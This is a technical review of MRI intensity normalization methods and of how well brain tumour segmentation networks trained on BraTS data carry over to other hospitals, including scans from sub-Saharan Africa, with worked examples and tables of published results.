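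The main setting is the spacing of the control points that shape the surface. N4's predecessor, N3, used 200 mm by default. Earlier evaluations cited by Tustison and colleagues found that 30 to 100 mm worked better at 3T, where the shading varies over shorter distances, but N3 failed at much smaller spacings. N4's fitting method works at those spacings. However, closer control points make the surface more flexible, so it can also follow a large lesion and flatten its contrast.

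N4 evens out intensities within a scan but does not put different scans on a common scale. If one scanner stores every value three times as high as another, that difference remains after N4. *Standardization of brain MR images across machines and protocols*, which used brain scans from 1.5T and 3T magnets, therefore ran N4 and then tried three ways of rescaling: z-scores, WhiteStripe and the histogram method of Nyúl and Udupa.

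### Z-scores and WhiteStripe

A z-score is a voxel's distance from the average brightness, counted in standard deviations:

z = (I − μ) / σ

I is the voxel's brightness, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of brightness across either the whole image or only the voxels inside a mask, an outline of the organ. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the manual for the free brain-scan package intensity-normalization, uses a brain mask.

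The mask matters because an MRI image contains a lot of air, and its share depends on how the operator framed the scan. Suppose tissue intensity in a scan averages 300 with a standard deviation of 60, and air has an intensity of 0. If air fills 40% of the image, a tissue voxel of 300 gets a whole-image z-score of 0.78. If air fills 60%, the same voxel gets 1.19. With a mask, the z-score is 0 in both cases.

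Most segmentation networks process a three-dimensional scan in blocks, or patches, so the software can compute μ and σ either once for the whole scan or separately for each patch. If it computes them once, the average brightness of each patch depends on where it lies. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) argues that this can slow training, and its network normalized each patch separately. It then had to do the same when outlining new scans, because otherwise the network would receive values unlike those it was trained on. Normalizing by patch also discards information, since a patch that lies entirely inside a tumour gets an average of 0, just like a patch of healthy tissue.

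WhiteStripe sets its scale from healthy white matter. It smooths the brain's histogram and finds the white matter peak, which is normally the highest one on T1-weighted scans. It then selects the voxels within five percentiles on either side, so a peak at the 70th percentile gives a stripe from the 65th to the 75th. It calculates μ and σ from this stripe and applies them to the whole image, which puts normal white matter near 0. Shinohara and colleagues introduced the method in *Statistical normalization techniques for magnetic resonance imaging* (2014), along with a set of criteria for any normalization, including that disease should not influence the result. WhiteStripe comes close to meeting that criterion as long as enough healthy white matter remains to form a peak. However, organs such as the knee and the prostate have no comparable reference tissue.

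### The histogram method of Nyúl and Udupa

Z-scores and WhiteStripe shift and stretch all the values in a scan by the same amounts. The method in Nyúl and Udupa's US patent, *Method for standardizing the MR image intensity scale*, can stretch dark values more than bright ones. A team runs its training step once for each body region and sequence, and its transformation step on every scan.

In training, the program separates the body from the background in each scan and finds a few landmarks in the histogram, such as the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles. It maps the lowest landmark to 0 and the highest to 100, then records where the median falls between them. For example, a training scan with landmarks at 10, 190 and 510 has its median 180/500 of the way up, at 36. A second scan with landmarks at 50, 402 and 850 has its median at 352/800, or 44. The average, 40, becomes the standard position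 of the median.

Now a new scan arrives with its landmarks at 20, 200 and 900. The program maps them to 0, 40 and 100 and draws a straight line between each pair of neighbours. A pixel of 500 lies between the second and third landmarks, so its new value is

40 + (500 − 200) / (900 − 200) × (100 − 40) = 65.7

A pixel value of 110 lies halfway between the first two and becomes 20. Each unit on the new scale covers 4.5 units of the old one below the median and 11.7 above it.

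The first version used the histogram's main peak as a landmark, but that peak is grey matter in some brain scans and white matter in others, so the program could match grey matter in one person to white matter in another. The median is a steadier landmark, and later versions add quartiles or every tenth percentile. The method's inventors, Nyúl and Udupa, tested it on 90 brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and report in *Standardizing the MR Image Intensity Scale and Its Applications* that tissue brightness became significantly more consistent.

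### How disease distorts the scale

All of this assumes that the same percentile falls in the same tissue in every patient. Take the new scan again and add a large bright lesion that pushes the median from 200 to 260, with the other two landmarks unchanged. The program now maps 260 to 40. Normal tissue at 200 becomes

(200 − 20) / (260 − 20) × 40 = 30

instead of 40. The healthy tissue hasn't changed, and neither has the scanner, yet the network receives values a quarter lower. The pixel of 500 also drops, from 65.7 to 62.5. A network that learned what normal tissue looks like at 40 may misread the healthy part of this scan, and the error grows with the size of the lesion.

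Z-scores have the same weakness. Suppose healthy tissue averages 200 with a standard deviation of 50, and a lesion with an average of 500 and the same standard deviation fills a tenth of the mask. The lesion raises the overall average to 230 and the standard deviation to 103. Compared with z-scores calculated from healthy tissue alone, the average for healthy tissue falls from 0 to −0.3, and the average for the lesion falls from 6 to 2.6.

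Nyúl and Udupa show a brain with a large tumour before and after standardization, using landmarks learned from patients with multiple sclerosis. But the pictures only show how the brain looks on a screen, and a radiologist would hardly notice the intensity of healthy tissue moving from 40 to 30.

### A comparison in three cancers

Duenweg, Bobholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer*, compared simple methods on scans from an unusually large number of patients: 641 men with prostate cancer, 956 people with glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour) and 236 women with breast cancer. Each group came from three sites or public datasets. The team used T2-weighted scans for the prostate, T1-weighted scans for the breast, and four types of image for the brain: T1-weighted scans with and without contrast agent, FLAIR, and ADC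 maps, which already have physical units.

The researchers left one set of scans unnormalized and rescaled the others in six ways. Four methods used a mask of the organ: division by the standard deviation, z-scoring, min-max scaling (which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1), and division by the maximum. The other two divided by the average intensity of a reference region, such as the bladder, a pelvic muscle, the fluid in the brain or the breastbone.

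They then compared average brightness between sites, manufacturers and field strengths, and between prostate scans with and without an endorectal coil, a receiver inside the rectum. An ordinary t-test looks for a difference, so failing to find one proves little. The team used a pair of one-sided tests that start from the opposite assumption, that the groups differ by at least a set margin. A small p-value is then evidence that they are equivalent. These are the numbers of comparisons in which average brightness passed at p < 0.05:

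| Method | Prostate (of 8) | Brain (of 20) | Breast (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Z-score | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| Min-max | 8 | 18 | 5 |
| Maximum | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| First reference region | 3 (bladder) | 11 (fluid) | 0 (breastbone) |
| Second reference region | 0 (muscle) | 19 (tumour) | 0 (chest) |

The z-score performed best everywhere because the test guaranteed it. The test checked whether the scans' averages agreed, and a z-score sets the average inside the mask to exactly 0 and the standard deviation to exactly 1 in every scan. Duenweg and colleagues suggest that the z-score could suit every organ, but even z-scored prostate scans would agree with z-scored breast scans on this test.

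The shape of the histogram is a more informative test. The team also compared skewness, which measures how lopsided a histogram is, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are. Kurtosis was not equivalent in any comparison under any method, and skewness was equivalent in only some. These results follow from the methods' arithmetic, although Duenweg and colleagues call for more research into them. All six methods only shift a scan's values or multiply them by a positive number, and neither step changes skewness or kurtosis. A histogram method could change the shape, but the team did not test one. They cite Shinohara and colleagues, who judged histogram matching "inappropriate for any study of images from multiple subjects".

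Comparisons between sites also cannot separate the effects of the scanner from those of the patients. The second prostate site had only 1.5T Philips scans made with an endorectal coil, and the third had only 3T Siemens scans made without one. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, which tend to be darker on T2-weighted scans, z-scores remove part of that real difference along with the scanner difference. Only the coil comparison used the same patients, 88 men who were scanned with the coil and again after its removal. Scaling by the pelvic muscle failed in that comparison, probably because the coil lies close to the muscle and brightens it.

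The radiomic features, about 200 numbers per scan that fixed formulas compute from brightness and texture, give better evidence for z-scores because agreement between groups is less built into the method. Z-scores and division by the standard deviation made the most features equivalent between groups. Agreement was highest in the prostate, where an average of about half the features were equivalent. These results still measure only agreement between sites. The team trained no network, so the study can't show which method makes a model more accurate at a new hospital.

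### Networks trained under different normalizations

In *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation*, Mills, Conaghan and Relton (2026) tested how seven normalizations affect segmentation accuracy. With each one, they trained nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures a segmentation network for each new dataset, to outline the menisci, the two pads of cartilage in the knee. The normalizations included z-scores, min-max scaling, the Nyúl and Udupa method, and a relative of WhiteStripe that standardizes by one peak of the histogram. The training scans came from a large American study of osteoarthritis, and the external test used 155 patients scanned on two machines at Stanford.

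On held-out scans from the training study, the average Dice scores of the seven normalization methods ranged from 0.887 to 0.891. At Stanford they ranged from 0.783 to 0.791. The Nyúl and Udupa method scored highest there, z-score normalization scored 0.0015 lower, and histogram equalization, which spreads the values evenly over the whole scale, scored lowest. The best and worst methods differed by less than 0.01, while the change of hospital lowered scores by about 0.10. In a statistical model of all the external scores, the choice of method explained 0.5% of the variation.

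The Nyúl and Udupa method made the histograms of the two collections look much more alike than z-scores did, but the Dice scores were nearly the same. Volume measurements were slightly better with the Nyúl and Udupa method, since the network with z-scores underestimated the volume of the menisci by about 2%.

Brightness was evidently not the main problem at Stanford. The two collections used the same family of sequence but different TE and TR. The Stanford sequence also produced two images per knee, which the researchers had to merge into one. Different people drew the reference outlines for the two collections. The Stanford patients had more knee disease, although Mills and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between Stanford scans with and without a recorded abnormality.

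The choice of method mattered more for white-matter lesions. In *Effect of Intensity Standardization on Deep Learning for WML Segmentation*, Ghazvanchahi, Maralani and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on 60 FLAIR scans, 20 from each of the three large manufacturers, once without normalization and once with each of four methods. They tested each version on 128 3T scans from three other studies at 37 centres. One method, IAMLAB, which they developed for FLAIR, reduces noise, runs N4 and multiplies each scan by a factor that aligns its histogram peak with that of a reference.

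| Normalization | Dice, same collection | Dice, new studies | False lesion volume, new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Nyúl and Udupa | 0.76 | 0.54 | 109% |
| WhiteStripe | 0.78 | 0.62 | 48% |
| Z-score | 0.78 | 0.62 | 55% |
| IAMLAB | 0.78 | 0.64 | 29% |

The last column gives the volume that the network marked wrongly, as a share of the true lesion volume. With the Nyúl and Udupa method, the network marked a volume of healthy tissue as lesion that was larger than the true lesion volume. The method's sensitivity to disease may explain this. A brain measures roughly 1,000 ml, so the brightest 1% of its voxels fill about 10 ml. The 99th percentile is probably a lesion intensity in a person with 20 ml of lesions, but it is a healthy-tissue intensity in a person with 3 ml. Moving it to the same place on the scale for both people makes the second person's healthy tissue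 as bright as the lesions in the training scans. Knees vary less in this way, which could be why the same method came first in the knee study.

IAMLAB was the best single method and improved the outlines in 98 of the 128 scans. Its developers ran the comparison and also drew the reference outlines for the new studies, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. A majority vote among all five networks did slightly better, with a Dice score of 0.65. But voting usually helps, and the team didn't test a vote among five networks that all used the same normalization.

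IAMLAB also brought the scans' histograms much closer together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a scan's histogram departs from the average one, fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but Dice rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. With IAMLAB, Dice was still 0.14 lower on the new studies than on the training collection, nearly as large a drop as the 0.15 without normalization.

### What rescaling cannot repair

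A theorem that Nyúl and Udupa prove about their method partly explains these modest gains. If the output scale is wide enough, the program never merges two different input values and keeps them in the same order, so a user can undo the transformation without losing information. But the program adds no information that could help tell tissues apart. Two voxels with the same brightness before standardization have the same brightness afterwards, even if one is grey matter and the other white.

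In the spin-echo example from the start of the report, white and grey matter gave signals of 27.0 and 26.4 at 1.5T, and 22.9 and 17.8 at 3T. Multiplying the 1.5T signals by 8.5 and subtracting a constant turns them exactly into the 3T signals, widening the difference between the tissues from 0.6 to 5.1, but it also multiplies the noise by 8.5. If the noise in both original scans has a standard deviation of 1, a program that classifies equal numbers of grey and white voxels by brightness alone gets a little over 60% right at 1.5T and about 99% at 3T. Rescaling the 1.5T scan does not improve its accuracy.

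Rescaling can't swap the brightness order of two tissues either. On a T1-weighted scan, fluid is darkest, then grey matter, then white matter. On FLAIR, fluid is also darkest, but grey matter is usually brighter than white. A curve that converts FLAIR values to T1-weighted ones would have to rise from fluid to white matter and then fall to grey matter. As it rose, it would pass through the new grey matter value, so some voxels that mix fluid and white matter would end up looking like grey matter.

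Changing the order of intensities requires a method that uses more than the brightness of single voxels. Hays and colleagues trained a program of this kind on scans of 996 people from 132 scanners. Three networks separate a scan into anatomy, contrast and image quality, and a fourth part redraws the anatomy with the contrast of a chosen target scan. The program can combine several sequences of the same person, so a T2-weighted scan can supply a boundary that the T1-weighted scan lacks. Where no sequence shows the boundary, such a program has to fill it in from the brains it was trained on, with the same risk of false detail as networks that enhance low-field scans.

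### The case for augmentation

Augmentation changes the training scans instead of the hospital's scans. At each training step, the software alters the images at random, and the network must still produce the same outline. By default, nnU-Net rotates, mirrors and resizes scans, adds noise and blur, lowers the resolution, changes brightness and contrast, and applies gamma correction, which bends the brightness scale along a random curve. The brightness, contrast and gamma changes imitate the kind of differences that standardization is meant to remove, so a network trained with them has less need of a common intensity scale.

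This may explain why normalization mattered little in the knee study, which used nnU-Net's defaults, and more in the lesion study, whose augmentation only rotated, shifted, stretched and resized the scans. The studies also differ in organ and network, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Augmentation can also prepare a network for changes that rescaling cannot undo, such as blur or missing raw data. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations*, Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) added two unusual augmentations to nnU-Net, neither of which imitates a particular scanner. MixUp blends two training scans, and their outlines, in random proportions. Auxiliary Fourier augmentation (AFA) changes one randomly chosen spatial frequency, which adds faint stripes to the image.

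They trained networks on 139 prostate scans from a public collection called Prostate158 and tested them on 19 more from the same collection. They also tested them on copies of those 19 with 14 kinds of simulated change, including stronger shading, altered contrast, noise, movement and missing raw data. The external test used 141 scans from ProstateX, a Dutch collection. The Dice scores were:

| Augmentation in training | Prostate158 | Prostate158, altered | ProstateX |
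|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.789 | 0.705 | not tested |
| nnU-Net defaults | 0.825 | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Defaults and MixUp | 0.832 | 0.758 | 0.737 |
| Defaults and AFA | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| Defaults, MixUp and AFA | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.732 |

MixUp raised the score on the external ProstateX scans by 0.032 without lowering accuracy on the original scans. That gain is about four times the spread between the best and worst normalizations in the knee study. A network trained on ProstateX itself scored 0.826, so MixUp closed about a quarter of the gap. The gain was smaller in heart scans, from 0.870 to 0.880. Without the default augmentations, MixUp did not help, and it lowered Dice on the altered scans from 0.705 to 0.696, though that drop may be due to chance.

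SynthSeg takes the idea furthest. It trains on random contrasts, so it can handle scans where the order of tissue brightness is swapped, which no rescaling method can do. It still can't recover lost contrast.

The evidence supports adding augmentation to simple normalization more than replacing normalization with it. Vaish and colleagues kept nnU-Net's default preprocessing in every run, which for MRI includes a z-score for each scan. Neither they nor the knee and lesion teams trained a network with strong augmentation and no normalization. A z-score takes very little computation, and without one, a scan with values in the thousands could fall far outside the range that random brightness changes cover.

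## Brain tumour segmentation: from research data to hospital scans

Most networks that outline brain tumours have been trained on one public collection, the scans from the Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) challenge, which began in 2012. The 2021 edition, which many later studies use, has 1,251 training cases of glioma, the most common malignant brain tumour, scanned before surgery. *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR* excluded the University of Pennsylvania's patients, leaving 848 cases, so that university supplied about a third of the 2021 training cases.

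Each patient has four scans: T1-weighted, T1-weighted after an injection of contrast agent, T2-weighted and FLAIR. The contrast agent leaks out of damaged blood vessels and brightens nearby tissue on T1-weighted images. Annotators use the four scans to outline three nested regions. The enhancing tumour is the part that brightens after the injection. The tumour core also includes dead tissue and is roughly what a surgeon would remove. The whole tumour also includes the surrounding oedema (swelling), which is bright on FLAIR.

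*The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers prepare each case. A program aligns the contrast scan with a standard brain atlas, aligns the other three scans with the contrast scan, and resamples everything to 1 mm voxels. A neural network then removes the skull, and a person checks the result. The program runs N4, the shading correction, only to help with the alignment, then discards the corrected images because the correction can wipe out the tumour's signal.

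BraTS scans come from routine hospital examinations, but the organizers have selected and prepared them. A new patient's scan may have slices 5 mm thick, lack a sequence or show a cavity from an earlier operation. The delay between contrast injection and scan also varies, and the enhancing region can look larger after a longer delay because more of the contrast agent has leaked out. Resampling a 5 mm slice to 1 mm voxels matches the BraTS voxel size but adds no detail.

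Preparing the scans also removes information about how they were acquired. Converting the files strips out the header, as Adewole, Rudie and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*, and resampling hides the original slice thickness. When a model fails on a scan, researchers usually can't look up which scanner or settings produced it.

### From two institutions to thirty-two

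AlBadawy, Saha and Mazurowski (2018), in *Deep learning for segmentation of brain tumors*, ran an early test of how well networks transfer between hospitals, using scans of 44 people with glioblastoma from two institutions. Networks trained on other patients from the same institution as the test patients had Dice scores of 0.72 and 0.76 at the two institutions. Networks trained at the other institution scored 0.68 and 0.59, which is 0.04 and 0.17 lower. The team did not determine why, and with so few patients the size of the loss is uncertain. Their networks were much simpler than today's, with four convolutional layers that classified small patches of the image.

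Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, report a far larger test, the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge. The organizers sent the models to the hospitals, which kept their patients' scans. The team ran 41 models, all trained on BraTS data, on scans from 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training data.

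The top-ranked model's median Dice score, averaged over the three regions, was above 0.9 at most institutions, compared with about 0.83 for agreement between human experts. At several institutions the models did worse, usually on the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. Scores differed much more between institutions than between the leading models at any one institution, so a hospital with poor results would have gained little by switching to another leading model.

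Very low scores occurred both at institutions that had supplied training scans and at new ones. Unfamiliar scanners therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the training scans may not cover every scanner a hospital owns. When Zenk and colleagues looked at some of the worst cases, many of the errors involved disease. The models marked bright areas from other illnesses as oedema and missed small enhancing spots away from the main tumour. They also marked tissue as enhancing when it had already been bright before the contrast injection.

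Only one of the 41 models had a component meant for new hospitals. The component recomputed some of the network's internal averages from each new scan, and the model came ninth. The six best models were all entries to the ordinary BraTS 2021 challenge, whose teams didn't know which hospital each training scan came from. This fits the view that the top models did well mainly because their training data was varied, but the models also differed in many other ways.

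Some of the reference outlines were also wrong. One of the organizers inspected 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. In 43 cases, annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour. Blood can be bright on T1-weighted scans both before and after the contrast injection, so it is easy to mistake for enhancement when looking only at the later scan. The fifth of cases with the lowest Dice scores (about 240) contained 54% of the faulty outlines (about 68), so more than a quarter of these apparent failures had a faulty reference. Leaving out the faulty cases did not significantly change the results, possibly because the training data contain similar errors.

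The high scores also need some caution. The FeTS hospitals started with the combined outlines of three BraTS-trained networks, which experts then corrected. A model of the same kind starts close to these corrected outlines, which may partly explain why the models agreed with them better than experts agree with each other.

### Scans from sub-Saharan Africa

Adewole and colleagues created BraTS-Africa because nobody knew whether networks trained on BraTS would work in sub-Saharan Africa, where many scanners produce images with poor contrast and resolution and patients often reach hospital late. According to DQBM's *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI* (2026), the challenge used scans of 115 adults from seven imaging centres in Nigeria.

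Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, tested two BraTS-trained systems on 95 of the African patients, 39 patients from a Spanish hospital and 24 BraTS patients not used in training. The first has two stages. A detector draws a box around the tumour on each slice, then a general-purpose network, SAM 2.1, outlines what is in the box. The second, MedSAM3, finds and outlines the tumour by itself.

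| | BraTS | Spanish hospital | BraTS-Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 24 | 39 | 95 |
| Field strength | 1.5T and 3T | 1.5T | 1.5T |
| Slice thickness | not reported | 1.2–4 mm (FLAIR) | 3–5 mm |
| Tumour contrast on FLAIR | 2.00 | 2.15 | 1.32 |
| Median tumour volume | 100 ml | 111 ml | 163 ml |
| Dice, MedSAM3 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage system, patients with Dice below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

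The contrast figure is the difference in brightness between tumour and normal brain, divided by the spread of brightness in normal brain. The Dice scores are for the whole tumour, after a program had removed stray fragments from the outlines. MedSAM3's Dice score was only 0.03 lower for the African patients than for the BraTS patients. Even this gap may overstate the drop, because the model's original training data probably included the 24 BraTS patients, which could have raised its score on them.

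The two-stage system's Dice score fell by 0.106. To find out which stage was responsible, Kaşkaya and Şen gave the outlining network, SAM 2.1, the correct box for each slice, taken from the reference outline. The drop shrank to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero, and no patient scored below 0.5. SAM 2.1 could therefore still handle African scans, but the detector often failed to find the tumour. In three patients the detector drew no box, so the Dice score was 0.

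The Spanish scans also came from 1.5T magnets, with some slices up to 4 mm thick, and the two-stage system had no such failures there. A 1.5T magnet alone therefore doesn't explain the African results. Lower contrast, thicker slices and larger tumours remain possible causes, although the detector's errors within each group were, if anything, worse for small tumours.

### What local training added

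*Topology-Driven Fusion of nnU-Net and MedNeXt* (2026) found little benefit from adding BraTS scans to African training data. An nnU-Net trained only on African scans had Dice scores of 0.930 for oedema and 0.906 for both the enhancing and non-enhancing parts of the tumour core. Training first on BraTS and then fine-tuning on African scans gave 0.936, 0.907 and 0.907.

The gain was much larger for SwinUNETR, a network built on transformers, which usually need more training data. *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods* (2025) gives its scores on 12 patients for three tumour regions:

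| Training scans for SwinUNETR | Lowest region | Highest region |
|---|---|---|
| African only | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| African and BraTS together | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BraTS first, then African | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Fine-tuning on African scans improved every network in that study. Mixing the two collections from the start did not help overall, although SwinUNETR did better on the mixture than on African scans alone.

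How much of a network is retrained may matter too. *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning for improved Convolutional Baseline for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2024) adapted a network trained on BraTS 2021 to the African scans by training only small added layers. The adapted network did better than one trained only on African scans. Retraining all the weights instead worked better for small regions, such as the enhancing tumour, when each lesion was scored separately.

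Results also improved in the challenge itself. Adewole, Rudie and colleagues (2026) report in *Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* that the six best methods of 2024 scored 9.4% higher on Dice than those of 2023. But the African collection grew substantially between the two years, according to *Advancing Precision*, a review of the BraTS datasets, so better methods and more local scans could both have contributed.

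None of these gains shows that the networks adapted to the scanner, because fine-tuning also teaches a network about larger tumours and how local radiologists draw outlines. For the 2023 challenge, annotators made the outlines by correcting the output of an nnU-Net trained on BraTS 2021, so the scores may also favour other nnU-Nets over equally accurate networks of a different type.

### Tests at other hospitals

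Agreement can look nearly perfect when the reference outlines are corrected versions of a network's own output. A hospital study, *Radiomic correlates with overall survival in glioblastoma*, outlined tumours with the BraTS Toolkit, a free package that combines several challenge networks. An experienced neuroradiologist corrected the outlines for a subset of patients, and the median Dice between the original and corrected versions was 0.995 for dead tissue, 0.998 for enhancing tumour and 0.972 for oedema. The radiologist therefore changed very little, but these scores don't measure how closely the original outlines would match ones drawn from scratch.

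*Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* used hand-drawn outlines. Its nnU-Net was trained on BraTS 2021 and ordinary clinical scans from 12 hospitals. The median Dice was 0.86 on held-out patients from the same sources and 0.93 on 227 patients from other hospitals, but the largest distance between the network's outline and the reference was also greater at the other hospitals, at 13.9 mm compared with 10.1 mm. Larger tumours at those hospitals could explain both results, since size tends to raise both Dice and distances in millimetres.

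Results can also differ sharply between regions of the same tumour. *Automated deep learning–based segmentation and volumetric analysis of meningiomas* tested a network on meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. Mean Dice for the tumour itself was 0.87 in cross-validation and 0.86 on external scans, but for the surrounding oedema it fell from 0.63 to 0.31.

Scanner differences could plausibly affect oedema more than the tumour. Oedema shows up on FLAIR, as do multiple sclerosis lesions, and Goodkin and colleagues found that the measured volume of those lesions nearly doubled between 1.5T and 3T in their patients. But oedema also has a vague edge that annotators may draw in different places, and some meningiomas cause very little of it, both of which tend to lower Dice. The drop from 0.63 to 0.31 could come from any of these.

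The tests at 32 institutions and in Nigeria used scans from before surgery, so their scores don't apply to patients in follow-up. Kaşkaya and Şen left out the later scans of their Spanish patients because neither system had trained on surgical cavities. Surgery often leaves blood in the brain, and both annotators and models in the FeTS challenge confused it with enhancing tumour. BraTS now has a separate collection of treated glioma scans from seven institutions in the United States and Germany.

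### Scanner, patients or annotators

The AlBadawy study can't separate the effects of scanners from those of patient differences, because both changed between its two institutions. Newer collections have the same problem. In the training data that Tang and colleagues describe, 16 of the 26 sites supplied only gliomas and two supplied only meningiomas. A network trained to distinguish the two tumours could do well by recognizing the site instead of the tumour, and a low segmentation score at a meningioma-only site could be due to the tumour type or the scanner.

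The FeTS analysis can identify annotation errors because someone inspected the outlines. It reveals little about the effect of scanners because the hospitals supplied little information about how they made the scans. Zenk and colleagues describe this missing information as a main limit on their search for causes.

Kaşkaya and Şen compared the nine African patients on whom the two-stage system failed with the other 86. Tumour contrast on FLAIR was lower in the nine (0.71 against 1.34), which suggests an effect of the scanner or its settings, though a tumour can also be faint for biological reasons. A simple rule classed the tumour as low in the brain and near the midline in four of the nine, four of the other 86 and none of the detector's 258 training patients. This is a difference between patients, so a better scanner wouldn't remove it. One patient's scan probably left out part of the brain.

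The Spanish results show that a preprocessing error can look like a scanner effect and make a hospital seem like a difficult site. The Spanish collection supplies its scans as z-scores, so the background around the brain has a negative value. Two steps in the researchers' preprocessing treated it as zero, and one of them discarded about half of the brain. After they corrected this, MedSAM3's Dice score rose by 0.08, and the drop in score from using the detector's boxes instead of correct ones shrank from 0.069 to 0.018.

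Scanning the same people on two machines is the clearest test of a scanner effect, but it is difficult with brain tumours, partly because the enhancing region depends on the contrast injection and its timing. An easier option is to average BraTS scans into 5 mm slices and run the same network on the original and averaged scans. This would measure the effect of slice thickness alone, although simulated scans can keep more detail than real 5 mm scans. Posselt and colleagues took a similar approach when they computed new echo times for FLAIR scans.

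### How an average hides complete misses

For the median African patient, using the detector's boxes instead of correct ones lowered Dice by only 0.016. The average drop was 0.091, and the nine failed cases accounted for 60% of the total. A hospital that looked only at the median would conclude that the system worked almost as well as it would with correct boxes, even though the system missed most or all of the tumour in about one patient in ten.

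A missed tumour can also have little effect on a single patient's score. Suppose a patient has two enhancing tumours, of 50 ml and 1 ml, and a network outlines the large one with a Dice score of 0.95 but misses the small one. The whole-brain Dice score is still 0.94, because the missed tumour is only 2% of the total volume. Recent BraTS challenges use a lesion-wise score, which averages the Dice scores of the individual tumours and counts a missed one as 0, giving 0.475 in this case. The small tumour could change the patient's surgery or radiotherapy.

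The gap between two networks can be much larger on one measure than on the other. In the comparison of nnU-Nets on African scans, the network that processed whole volumes scored 0.930 for oedema over the whole brain and 0.891 lesion by lesion. A version that processed one slice at a time scored 0.915 and 0.719. The two are almost equal on the usual whole-brain Dice score, but the second network missed many more separate areas of oedema or marked false ones.

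Averaging over all slices can also raise a score, because a slice without enhancing tumour counts as perfect when the network marks nothing. *GDNet*, a network tested on BraTS 2024 scans, had a Dice score of 0.65 for enhancing tumour on slices that contained some, but 0.92 over all slices. If the network left every slice without enhancing tumour blank, about three quarters of the slices would have to be of that kind to produce the higher score.

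False positives can be just as hard to notice. MedSAM3's boundary error exceeded 20 mm on 37 of the 95 African patients, and in all 37 the model had marked at least one spot that didn't touch the tumour. The spots were so small that they barely affected Dice. Keeping only the largest connected piece of each outline cut the number of patients with errors above 20 mm from 37 to 9. The same step made the two-stage system worse, because some of the pieces it removed were real tumour.

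Kaşkaya and Şen also looked for a warning sign that a hospital could use without a reference outline. Their rule flags a patient when the detector's longest run of consecutive slices with boxes is shorter than 27, the shortest such run among the 24 BraTS patients. It flagged 17 of the 95 African patients and caught eight of the nine failures. The nine false alarms were mostly patients with small tumours. Kaşkaya and Şen chose the form of the rule after seeing the failures, so it still needs testing on new patients.

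## Examinations with missing, substituted or mislabelled sequences

A tumour network trained on BraTS scans needs its four inputs in a fixed order: plain T1-weighted, contrast-enhanced T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR. A hospital examination can instead contain up to about 40 series, each of them one scan or one set of images computed from a scan (Reid, Gebre and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Classification of Head MR Series*). A program has to pick the right four, and sometimes one is missing.

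### How software finds the right scan

Scanners store images as DICOM files, whose headers are made up of labelled fields. The standard, DICOM (2019), requires a modality field, but its value is the same for every MRI scan, so most programs rely on Series Description, a line of free text, to identify the sequence. A proposed change to the standard, DICOM's *Add Performed Protocol Code Sequence wherever Protocol Name occurs*, lists this field as optional. It also lists a coded version, but the standard has no basic set of codes for it. Protocol Name, another common clue, is optional too, and Innolitics's online guide to the standard defines it as a "user-defined description".

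A simple routing rule might send a series to the FLAIR input if its description contains "FLAIR", and to the contrast input if it contains both "T1" and "post". Siemens scanners often name FLAIR scans "dark fluid", so the rule would miss them. It could also send T1-weighted FLAIR scans to the FLAIR input, even though they have the wrong image contrast. A German hospital may write "KM", short for *Kontrastmittel* (contrast agent), where an American one writes "post".

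A header can also describe the wrong scan if a technologist starts from a stored protocol and changes the settings but not the names. Helm, Mathai and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* that DICOM headers contain conflicting information about the type of sequence, so clinicians have to check that they are reading the right one.

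It is especially easy to mislabel whether a scan used contrast agent. Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* that staff often leave the contrast agent field in the header blank, and that plain and contrast-enhanced scans can otherwise have identical settings. If a technologist repeats the plain scan after the injection without renaming it, the two headers may differ only in the time the scan was taken.

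Salome, Sforazzini and colleagues (2023), in *MR-Class*, measured how often descriptions fail. They compared them with labels that people had assigned by looking at the images, in three collections of scans from patients with high-grade glioma. The collections contained 2,704 different descriptions. These are the shares of series whose description was misleading or too vague to identify the scan, in the largest collection and the only public one:

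| Type of series | Heidelberg hospital (20,101 series) | Public collection (3,522 series) |
|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted, plain | 15.1% | 13.4% |
| T1-weighted with contrast | 13.9% | 9.9% |
| T2-weighted | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| FLAIR | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| All series, including other types | 11.4% | 10.7% |

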